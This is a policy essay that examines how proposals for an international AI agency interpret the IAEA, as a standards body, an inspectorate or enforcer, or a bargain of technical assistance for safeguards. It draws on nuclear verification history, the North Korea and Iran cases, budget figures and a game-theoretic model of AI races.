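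Belfield also notes that the NPT supports the IAEA, whereas ICAO, IMO and FATF have no non-proliferation regime. The IAIO would differ less from the IAEA in this respect, because restrictions on chip exports would give it something similar to a non-proliferation regime.

### One data centre under three arrangements

Suppose a company plans to train a large AI model at its data centre. National law requires it to report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations, which Belfield describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024. The company must also report how it uses its chips.

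An advisory mission like those of IPPAS would focus on the regulator. It might check whether the regulator has the power to demand the reports and enough trained people to understand them. The mission would then make recommendations, which the government could ignore.

The IAIO would examine the same law and regulator, but it would then decide whether to certify the country. Its staff might never see the data centre. If the IAIO refused certification, the company could lose foreign customers and its chip supply even though it had followed every rule, because the whole jurisdiction would have failed.

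An agency that checked facilities would examine the data centre itself. One method, which Belfield takes from Shavit, is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could also visit to check the chips for tampering and compare what they find with the usage reports. Belfield describes these checks as work for national auditors, and suggests that an international agency could later monitor data centres in similar ways.

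If the company hid a training run, the facility checks might detect it directly, but the mission and the IAIO would probably miss it unless the regulator had already noticed. If the law had no rule about releasing dangerous models, anyone reviewing the law would see the gap at once, even if inspectors found every chip in order.

The choice matters most when a government is helping to hide a training run, because a check on jurisdictions relies heavily on the national regulator, which works for that government. In aviation this risk is usually tolerable, since governments don't want planes to crash. But NPT safeguards exist because a government might itself divert nuclear material to weapons. Trager and colleagues partly avoid the problem by leaving military AI out of their plan, but a government could still present a military project as civilian.

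### What the reading leaves out

The description of the IAEA as a standards and governance organization fits much of its work, including its safety standards, advisory missions and visits to assess safety culture. It fits safeguards poorly, where inspectors verify what a state has declared and don't rely on its regulator's self-assessment.

Most people who invoke the IAEA are thinking of inspections. OpenAI's founders asked for an authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, praises the agency because it works "inside the facilities where nuclear material is handled". He complains that the UN treats AI as something that arrives finished and then needs ethical guardrails, and his examples include the annual summits of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). He wants international technical staff who can examine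 a laboratory's work. Ho and colleagues class the ITU with the standard-setters, so Accascina is invoking the IAEA as an alternative to a standard-setter, while this view classifies the IAEA as one.

This is a stronger objection to the reading as an interpretation of the proposals than as a description of the agency. The IAEA does write safety standards, even if few people associate it with them.

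### Whether standards have to come first

Defenders of this view can reply that inspectors need standards to inspect against. Belfield's steps towards an AI agency put standards before inspection. National AI safety institutes first test models and compare methods, and governments then agree on common requirements. Compliance monitoring starts only after that, with simple checks on whether companies have published what they promised. Trial inspections of data centres come last.

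By July 2026 AI governance had not got far along this path. Accascina reports that British and American government institutes routinely test leading models under voluntary agreements, but that no multilateral body can examine a laboratory's work. A new agency might therefore spend its first years mostly on standards, even if its founders intended otherwise. The IAEA took four years to adopt its first safeguards document. Sepasspour and Law, whom Maas and Villalobos cite in *International AI Institutions*, note this gradual development, which may be too slow for AI.

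One weakness of the reply is that the organization that writes the standards need not be the one that checks them. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which international standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce obligations, and independent evaluators verify compliance.

The other weakness is that "standards" can mean either safety standards or the rules for checking that nuclear material isn't diverted. Belfield compares shared methods of testing AI to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but the agency runs safeguards and safety as separate programmes. The 1961 safeguards document didn't explain how to run a reactor safely. Inspectors can account for every gram of uranium at a badly run plant, because they need only a rule about diversion and a method of accounting, not a full set of safety standards.

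The argument that standards come first is stronger for an "IAEA for AI" than for the IAEA, because an AI inspectorate might need more of them. Diverting nuclear material is a breach in itself, whereas a large training run may be harmless. Belfield explains that governments use computing power as a proxy for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it. Inspectors would need agreed tests and limits to decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

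## The view that it is an inspectorate or an enforcer

People who know the IAEA mainly for its inspectors call it either a monitoring regime or an enforcement body. They often merge the two labels, although detecting a breach is different from punishing or stopping one. *AI needs UN oversight*, an opinion column in the Daily Monitor, credits the IAEA with "strong enforcement mechanisms" in arguing for a similar agency for AI. Choosing between the labels requires knowing who responds when an inspector finds something wrong, and how.

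### Safeguards step by step

The safeguards that the NPT requires rest on comprehensive safeguards agreements between the agency and each state. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspection works under these agreements. With the reporting procedure in the IAEA Statute added, there are six steps:

1. The state declares the facilities that hold its nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites, and hands over their designs.
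2. Operators keep accounts of the material, and the state passes the accounts to the agency.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count, weigh and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. The agency times its visits, usually every one, three or twelve months, so that it would notice missing material before anyone could finish a weapon with it.
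4. The secretariat analyses the results. If the figures don't add up, it asks the state for an explanation, repeats the measurements, or requests a special inspection with wider access than usual. It then concludes whether the material is still in peaceful use.
5. The Board of Governors, whose members are governments, decides whether the state is in non-compliance.
6. The Board reports the breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or leave the matter alone. If it imposes them, each government has to carry them out at home.

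The agency's own power ends at the sixth step, once the Board has sent its report. Baker doubts that the agency's few penalties, such as withdrawing help, would do much to deter a state that wants a bomb.

The third step depends on statistics, because inspectors can't measure everything precisely. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and the state wants to remove 8 kg, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one weapon. If the state empties eight cans, a rough weighing will identify any empty can, but inspectors would have to weigh about 50 cans at random for a 90 per cent chance of including one. If it instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a rough weighing might miss the loss, but precisely measuring five random cans would give a better than 90 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore measure many containers roughly and a few precisely.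 Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. He also reports that some critics think a weapon needs far less than 8 kg, in which case a state could take enough for one without reaching the amount inspectors are looking for.

Careful measurement achieves little if the plutonium is in a building the state never declared. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it. But the inspectors still have to know where to look, and according to Baker they learn this mainly from national intelligence agencies, whose tips appear to be irreplaceable. The IAEA doesn't claim that a state with only the basic agreement has no secret facilities.

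The Board can report a state when the agency can't verify its compliance, even without proof that it is building a weapon. Baker sums up this principle as "guilty until verified innocent". In practice, he adds, the agency seems to save its reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The Board therefore has some discretion over which cases become international disputes, which a service that only took measurements would not have.

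### The case for "monitoring regime"

Wasil and colleagues list the IAEA's powers as inspecting facilities, verifying non-proliferation and reporting violations. Their other case studies suggest why these powers matter. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining it, and defectors exposed the programme. The chemical weapons organization, whose designers modelled it on the IAEA, does have inspectors. Neither the IAEA nor the chemical weapons organization has an army, so the difference between them and the biological convention is that they can check compliance.

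Baker compares the IAEA with other ways of checking whether states comply. The United States and the Soviet Union verified some missile limits with satellites alone, and later treaties added mutual inspections. Sensors around the world monitor for nuclear tests. None of these systems punishes anyone, but Baker can still rank them by whether they caught violations. In his account, the strongest version of IAEA safeguards, which includes the Additional Protocol, had no known major failures, while the weaker earlier version repeatedly missed secret facilities.

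The agency's size also fits this label, because it is large enough to account for plutonium but too small to coerce a government. It had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, puts the whole organization at around 2,500 staff, less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department.

The label "monitoring regime" leaves out the fifth step, in which the Board can find a state in non-compliance. That finding is a formal judgement about the state's obligations, which goes beyond passing on data. But if enforcement means imposing consequences, "monitoring regime" is still closer to the agency's powers than "enforcement body" is.

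### The case for "enforcement body"

The enforcement model in *International AI Institutions* doesn't require an institution to punish anyone. Maas and Villalobos describe the network of test-ban sensors as "monitoring and enforcing" nuclear test bans, though sensors can't punish governments. They evidently count an institution as enforcing a ban if it helps make the ban work.

Nindler proposes an International Enforcement Agency that would carry out a treaty on safe AI research and development and draft safety protocols. He takes as precedents the IAEA's inspections and the organization that runs the test-ban sensors. He allows for force in extreme cases under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the agency, like the IAEA, would depend on the Security Council for its strongest power.

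Chesterman wants an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with "a graduated approach to enforcement" and a few red lines. States would give up both weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and AI systems that carry a real risk of escaping control altogether. They would also have to stop people from deploying AI that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

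The tasks Chesterman then gives the agency, such as writing safety standards and tracing "rogue" systems, include no penalty. He says that the IAEA lacks enforcement powers of its own and has relied on the Security Council in extreme cases. He regards the general weakness of international law as deliberate, because fewer states would accept stricter rules or join stronger institutions. Any enforcement power his agency had would have to come from the public authority of states.

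A few proposals fit the narrow meaning. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, whom Maas and Villalobos also list under this model, want a "global watchdog agency" with the authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The IAEA has no such authority, so the proposals that most deserve to be called enforcement are the ones that least resemble it.

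### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in safeguards inspectors in 1992. Their samples contradicted its declaration, and the country seemed to have separated plutonium more often than it had reported. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 1 April its Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

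The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States instead negotiated a freeze of the plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and in February 2003 the Board reported it to the Council again. The Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, a few days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

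The agency detected the original discrepancy, with American help, and the Board decided that it was a breach. The Council did not impose serious consequences until more than thirteen years after the first report, and by then North Korea had tested a bomb. The monitoring succeeded, but enforcement failed after the agency had finished its part.

### Iran

The agency had outside help in uncovering Iran's secret programme, which an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors then investigated and found breaches. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed a series of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

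In 2018 the United States left the agreement and brought back its own sanctions, although Iran was still complying, according to the agency's reports. The American government objected to what the agreement left out, such as ballistic missiles, so the inspectors' reports of compliance couldn't prevent the sanctions. Iran later began to break the agreement's limits.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military targets, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Security Council had authorized neither attack. The Board's vote probably didn't cause Israel's campaign, since Israel could hardly have prepared one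 of that size overnight.

UN sanctions returned in late September 2025, and the Board's finding didn't formally trigger these either. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 agreement. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran, Russia and China said the move was invalid. In November the Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium and the bombed sites, which inspectors had been unable to check since the attacks.

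In 2025 the inspectors detected the problem and the Board decided it was non-compliance. Two governments then imposed consequences by force, and three others triggered the return of sanctions through the Council. The agency imposed no consequences itself and lost much of its access to what it was supposed to inspect.

### What inspection adds to enforcement

Defenders of the enforcement label can reply that punishment is only the last part of enforcement. A speed camera helps enforce the limit even though it can't collect the fine. Baker makes a similar argument about treaties. If monitoring is weak, a state has less reason to fear exposure. It may also cheat because it expects others to cheat first, and if it does cheat, others are less likely to stop it in time. Inspectors can therefore prevent breaches that will not appear in a list of cases brought to the agency's Board.

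Inspections can also lead to penalties that would otherwise be hard to justify. Baker asks why the agency should investigate a secret site that intelligence services already know about. He tentatively suggests that other states are more likely to believe an international body than a rival's spies. The first Iranian case supports him, because the exiles' announcement in 2002 did not bring UN sanctions by itself. The Council acted only after inspections and a report from the Board.

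This reply shows that the agency is part of an enforcement system, but the label then describes several institutions together. The NPT contains the obligation, the agency checks whether states meet it, and the Council decides on sanctions that governments carry out. A country that wanted "enforcement" for AI and copied only the agency would get inspectors and a board without the treaty or the sanctions. One criticism in *International AI Institutions* is that such an agency's strength depends on supportive treaties and on specific incentives for states to take part.

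### Whether inspectors could find anything to count

The most common technical objection is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, a physical material that inspectors can find and measure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and lists AI's digital, hard-to-detect nature among the differences that critics raise. Chesterman concedes much of this even though he wants an agency. He writes that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and that weaponized AI "promises to be neither".

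*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of inspecting AI to a measurement problem. Arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Researchers are studying what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

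Belfield's answer, that inspectors can watch the training instead of the finished model, depends on how large the training is. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The chips also come from very few suppliers, with only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods. He says the argument would weaken if the best models needed less computing power or if training were spread over many sites.

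The more recent evidence that Gomes collected in April 2026 supports Belfield on the largest projects. The infrastructure for advanced training was still becoming more concentrated. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, so an inspectorate could cover most of it through agreements with those two countries.

But Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or some 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. This is a tiny fraction of what Belfield expects a frontier training run to need in 2030, although it was only one network. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a bigger problem for his argument, because its Chinese developer worked under export restrictions and claimed to match leading models at a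 fraction of the cost. If such savings continue, a dangerous model might not need a conspicuous data centre.

Inspectors would also lose track of a model once its developer had published it. People can run smaller published models on ordinary computers, and Gomes cites findings that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Enriched uranium remains physical and scarce after it leaves the plant, whereas anyone can copy a published model. Belfield's reply therefore still works for producing the largest models in 2026, but much less well for their later use. None of this evidence shows whether a large training run spread over many small sites would escape notice.

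If the objection is right, it weakens the case for the monitoring label most, since an AI inspectorate would have too little to inspect. The broad enforcement category would be less affected because it also includes bans, licences and export controls, which governments can adopt without a method of accounting for AI. The biological convention shows, though, how badly a ban can work when nobody checks compliance. The objection doesn't change the classification of the IAEA itself, and it doesn't really change that of a proposal either, because a proposal is classified by the institution it describes, even if that institution's inspectors would find nothing.

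### Whether states would let them in

*International AI Institutions* summarizes Drexel and Depp's political objection that even if the IAEA model could work technically for AI, such intense oversight would probably be too difficult to negotiate.

Much in the history of arms control supports them. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in early missile talks because it feared espionage, as Baker notes. The United States rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI developers have secrets of both kinds. States can also withdraw access after granting it, as Russia did in 2022 when it halted American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were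 vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

Baker is more optimistic, on certain conditions. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Data centre locations are no more sensitive than these. He suggests starting with a limited system, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For example, inspections of medium-range missiles came before inspections of long-range ones.

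His conditions are demanding, though. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check AI chips without revealing what the chips are computing. He also thought in 2023 that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing. His evidence that states have accepted comparable intrusions before makes Drexel and Depp's conclusion less certain, but it doesn't establish that states would accept them for a technology that so many companies use for ordinary business.

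Political resistance would probably limit enforcement before it limited monitoring. Governments might agree to report their large data centres, and perhaps to admit inspectors, long before they agreed to automatic penalties. If they refused even inspectors, the body would do the standard-setting and advisory work of the previous category, though people might well still call it an "IAEA for AI".

### Whose powers count

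People who agree on every step of the safeguards procedure can still disagree about whether the IAEA is an enforcer, because some count only the institution's own powers and others also count those of the regime around it. If only its own powers count, the IAEA is a monitoring body that can also make formal findings of non-compliance. If the regime's powers count too, it is part of an enforcement body that also includes the NPT, the Security Council and the governments that apply sanctions.

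Whether the IAEA is an inspectorate or an enforcer depends on whether a typology counts the powers of the wider regime or only the institution's own, so more facts about the IAEA wouldn't settle the question. The rule would have to be stated and applied to every institution on the list, and either choice has awkward results. If the regime counts, the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose is also an enforcer, because states would restrict trade with countries it refused to certify, yet Maas and Villalobos list it under coordination. If only an institution's own powers count, the enforcement category is nearly empty. Chesterman calls the Security Council an outlier among international bodies because it has "real teeth", and even the Council needs governments to carry out its decisions.

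The Iranian case supports classifying an institution by its own powers, at least when the question is what the agency itself contributes. Sanctions followed when the IAEA reported breaches in the 2000s, but American sanctions returned in 2018 while it was reporting compliance. The inspectors were doing the same kind of work both times, so the difference came from governments' decisions. When the question is whether a whole system could stop a determined state, there is good reason to include the powers of the wider regime, but a typology that does so should name the regime's other members.

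The choice of rule also affects how the proposals compare with the IAEA. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could itself restrict how widely companies deploy their systems. A typology that counts only an institution's own powers would classify the "IAEA" they proposed as an enforcement body, but not the actual IAEA.

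## The view that it is a bargain of promotion and safeguards

Safeguards are intrusive, and most states that accept them have no plan to build a bomb. One explanation for why they agree is that they get help with nuclear technology in return. On this view, the IAEA's defining feature is its dual mandate to spread the benefits of nuclear technology and guard against its military use. A new body that did only one of these would be a different kind of institution. An "IAEA for AI" in this sense would help countries obtain and use AI on condition that they let it check how they use it.

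### The exchange in the Statute and the NPT

The two objectives in Article II of the IAEA Statute, promotion and safeguards, work as an offer and its condition. The safeguards objective covers only assistance that the agency itself provides, requests or supervises. Article XI sets out the procedure. A state that wants help with a project such as a reactor applies to the Board, which considers the special needs of poorer regions and whether the state could get the money and materials elsewhere. If the Board approves, the state signs one agreement that covers both the supply and the safeguards. A state that breaches the agreement can lose the agency's help, as one would expect when a customer breaks a supplier's terms, though this looks weak as a punishment.

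The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contains a later version of the bargain, this time between groups of states. Article III requires safeguards in states without nuclear weapons and forbids every member to supply those states with nuclear material or specialized equipment unless safeguards cover the material. Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. A clause in Article III links the two by requiring that safeguards not hamper members' economic or technological development. The bargain also includes disarmament, as Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

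The agency has a smaller part in this second exchange, so the bargain arguably now belongs more to the treaty than to the agency. Article III names the IAEA as the verifier, but Article IV doesn't mention it. The duty to help falls on states that are able to, alone or with other states or international organizations. The agency was to be both supplier and inspector under the Statute, but under the NPT it is the inspector and only one of many possible suppliers.

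### Technical cooperation, the fuel bank and the budget

Most of the agency's help today has little to do with reactor fuel. Its technical cooperation programme supports projects in developing countries, and its current initiatives include cancer care, food security and diseases that pass from animals to people. In the foreword to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the Director General reports that 20 countries joined in the last ten years, bringing membership to 180, and attributes this growth to the appeal of using nuclear technology for development. That explanation is plausible for countries that have hospitals but no nuclear power stations, though the head of an agency has an obvious reason to offer it in a budget document.

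The fuel bank is closer to what the Statute's drafters had in mind. It is at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, received its first uranium in 2019, and can hold about 90 tonnes, roughly enough for the core of one large power reactor. Donors paid for it. A country that builds its own enrichment plant to secure its fuel supply also gains a means of making bomb material, and the bank gives countries one less reason to build such plants. The assistance therefore itself helps prevent proliferation, besides rewarding states for accepting inspectors.

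The agency's operational regular budget for 2026 is €436.1 million:

| Programme | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 39% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environmental protection | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |

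Verification is the largest item. The three promotional programmes, in the second to fourth rows, come to €127.3 million, or 29 per cent. But for technical cooperation, this budget covers only management. The projects are funded separately, mostly by voluntary contributions, and the agency expects that funding to reach €129.1 million in 2026. With that money included, promotion receives about 50 per cent more than verification. Neither figure includes another €159.4 million of planned activities for which the agency still needs donors. Staff costs take up 74 per cent of the operational budget, so the shares in the table probably also show roughly how staff are divided.

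This difference in funding goes back to the Statute. Under Article XIV, all members must share the cost of safeguards as an administrative expense, while user charges and voluntary contributions pay for materials and services. Safeguards therefore have more secure funding than the projects do.

Developing countries object to this. At an IAEA budget meeting in February, their negotiating group, the G-77 (2026), and China jointly asked for a budget that reflects the "equal importance" of promotion, safety and safeguards, and for "sufficient, assured and predictable" money for technical cooperation. The EU's statement on the same 2027 budget update also supported technical cooperation, but stressed that the agency has legal obligations under its safeguards agreements and will probably need more money to meet them. States tend to press for their own priorities at budget meetings, but the developing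 countries evidently regard assistance as something the agency owes them.

### Why a leader and a laggard might both agree

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when an exchange of this kind could hold between rivals with no higher authority to enforce it. In their model, a leader and a laggard do research over many rounds. Research costs money, and discoveries come by chance. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, but its first deployment may cause an accident that hurts both sides. A discovery may also produce "transformative AI", which brings a large prize to whoever gets there first and a loss to the other.

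Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives tested technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader gives up exclusive use of its older discoveries but no longer has to fear losing the race or suffering from accidents the laggard would have caused.

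Whether both sides prefer this to racing depends on the gap between them. When the prize is big and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither small nor very large. If it is small, the laggard may think it can win, and if it is very large, the leader has little to fear and keeps its discoveries to itself. When the prize is small, the laggard would gladly drop out whatever the gap, but the leader no longer cares enough about a race to make concessions to avoid one. *International AI Institutions* reports the argument for laggards who are hopelessly behind. In the model, such a laggard may have nothing to bargain with, although it agrees to stay out in some cases where everyday benefits are low.

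Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail because the leader may stop paying once its lead is large enough. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead and would stop paying at five, when it would no longer fear a race. At a lead of four, the laggard can see that the next discovery will end the payments and leave it too far behind to compete, so it starts racing again. The leader foresees this at a lead of three and stops paying first. The same reasoning applies at a lead of two, so the two sides never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to resume the race. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, and for some parameter values in the model, only payments work.

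Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain can still hold when transformative AI is a long way off, or when accidents are likely or severe, because cheating isn't worthwhile in those cases. If the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule, and this arrangement also holds under some conditions.

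Stafford and Trager's "The IAEA Solution" takes its name from the assistance the IAEA provides, not the inspections most people mean when they invoke the agency. The paper's model includes no inspectors, and in some cases doesn't need any.

The model leaves practical questions open, such as how to measure a unit of AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. The more serious simplification is probably the number of players, because a real leader would face several laggards at different distances, and a deal that suited one might not suit another.

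### Proposals with a dual mandate

In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) discuss what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's double mission to promote and control nuclear technology. Lewis Ho is also the first author of the typology that listed the agency's inspections and its fuel bank under different models. He and his coauthors sorted functions in order to design new bodies, so they had reason to treat the agency's functions separately.

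Belfield offers the most detailed plan of this kind. His International AI Agency would develop standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect compliance with them, and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. Its mandate, adapted from Article II of the IAEA Statute, would be to enlarge the contribution of frontier AI to "peace, health and prosperity" while ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed it unsafely. The promotion work could include training people, helping countries build computing infrastructure, and agreeing on joint projects that use AI for public goods.

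Countries would join mainly because of a second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. This is closer to the NPT's rule on supply than to the fuel bank, because the exporting states would control the chips and the agency would only decide which countries qualified. It is also less of a benefit, since many countries can already buy such chips and would risk losing that access.

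Belfield describes five phases leading to his agency, none of them devoted to sharing benefits. He does discuss access under the third, mentioning French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. But if states accept inspectors because they get benefits in return, one would expect the benefits to arrive at least as early as the inspections.

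### What separate headings leave out

Categories based on single functions describe what an institution does, but they have no natural place to record a bargain, in which one function is the condition for another. Suppose a bank lends to a company on condition that it can examine the company's books. Listing the loan under finance and the examination under auditing would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the company opened its books to get the loan.

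Similarly, a typology that puts the fuel bank under benefits and inspections under enforcement makes the bank look like aid and the inspections look like an imposition. This leaves it unclear why the aid comes with safeguards and why so many states signed up for inspections. A government that used such a list to design an AI agency might choose only the inspectorate and then find that countries without leading AI companies saw no reason to join.

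The typologists know that promotion and safeguards are linked, and Klein and Patrick even keep the whole NPT exchange under one heading. The link is easy to miss mainly for readers who look only at the headings.

### Promoting and policing

From the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were weak, and that it put the industry's growth first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and separated the two roles. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

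The comparison with the IAEA is imperfect, because the Commission licensed the reactors of companies it wanted to succeed. Stricter rules raised those companies' costs, which gave the Commission a standing reason to be lenient. The IAEA does not license anyone, and its safeguards inspectors look for diverted material, not for safety defects that are expensive to fix. Its promotional side would gain little from overlooking a diversion, since a bomb made with material from a project it had assisted would damage the reputation of peaceful nuclear energy.

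The agency has a different conflict, which may be worse, because its help can bring a country closer to a weapon. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow which suggest that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Brown and Kaplow looked specifically at the agency's technical cooperation. Some of this correlation may arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian help. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. But if the assistance does contribute to proliferation, honest and careful inspectors wouldn't solve the problem.

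Belfield's agency would resemble the American commission more than the IAEA does. It would both promote frontier AI and set its safety standards, so its staff might well hesitate to make a strict ruling that delayed a model their own programmes needed.

Congress's remedy could work internationally without ending the exchange. One body could distribute the benefits and another could inspect, with only states that pass inspection eligible for the benefits. The NPT already links separate institutions this way by making supply between states depend on IAEA safeguards, and Belfield's chip agreement would do the same. The objection therefore applies more to putting both tasks in one organization than to the bargain itself. A typology could also correctly list the two bodies separately, as long as it mentioned the rule that connects them.

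### Whether AI needs a promoter

The other common objection is that AI already has plenty of promoters. In the 1950s, few companies would have built reactors without government support. AI companies build data centres for commercial reasons, and Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. An international agency with a duty to speed this up would seem redundant, and people who think AI is moving too fast would consider it harmful.

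One reply is that the IAEA's promotion consists largely of distributing equipment and training through technical cooperation, which matters most to countries that couldn't easily pay for them. AI has a similar inequality. Belfield expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to train frontier models. A brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, proposes an International Data-Based Systems Agency and draws on the IAEA both for managing risks and for "fostering equitable technological progress". The G-77's complaints in Vienna suggest that developing countries would want firm funding for the second purpose if they joined such a body.

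This answers the part of the objection about need, but a benefit can induce restraint only if someone can withhold it. Anyone can download a published model, whether or not their government has admitted inspectors. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let a laggard use its technology over the internet without revealing how it works, but that would be a weak inducement if a competing company sold the same access to everyone. Advanced chips are more promising, because so few companies can make them. But they would appeal most to countries that can't produce their own. They would be a much weaker inducement for the United States, whose companies design most of them, or for China if its own chips become good enough, and an inspectorate would most need to visit data centres in those two countries.

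### Why states accepted safeguards

How far the exchange defines the IAEA depends on why states accepted safeguards: for the assistance, for their security, or under pressure.

The negotiating history supports the view that assistance was part of the bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. According to Stafford and Trager, many states without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967 and added the articles on sharing peaceful technology before the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite as a dissenter, argues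 that the United States never committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. But he also records that many governments wanted something in exchange for joining.

Governments may later have decided whether to sign for reasons other than the demands they made in negotiations. Gibbons's 2020 study, which Stafford and Trager also cite, examines that decision more directly. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join.

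The security explanation starts from fear of nuclear war, which Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, treat as a key motive for creating both the agency and the NPT. The treaty's preamble begins with the devastation such a war would cause. A state that worries about its neighbour's intentions gains from having inspectors there, and may accept them at home in return. On this explanation, safeguards are the benefit and technical assistance is an extra. Stafford and Trager also allow for this, since they list security guarantees among the things states received.

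Pressure is hard to separate from assistance. A supplier that refuses to sell reactor fuel until its customer signs a treaty is offering a reward or making a threat, depending on what the customer had before. Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian assistance helped to persuade, but Ukraine had other reasons too. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 after years of pressure from Washington and Moscow, and it received security assurances as well as fuel for its power stations.

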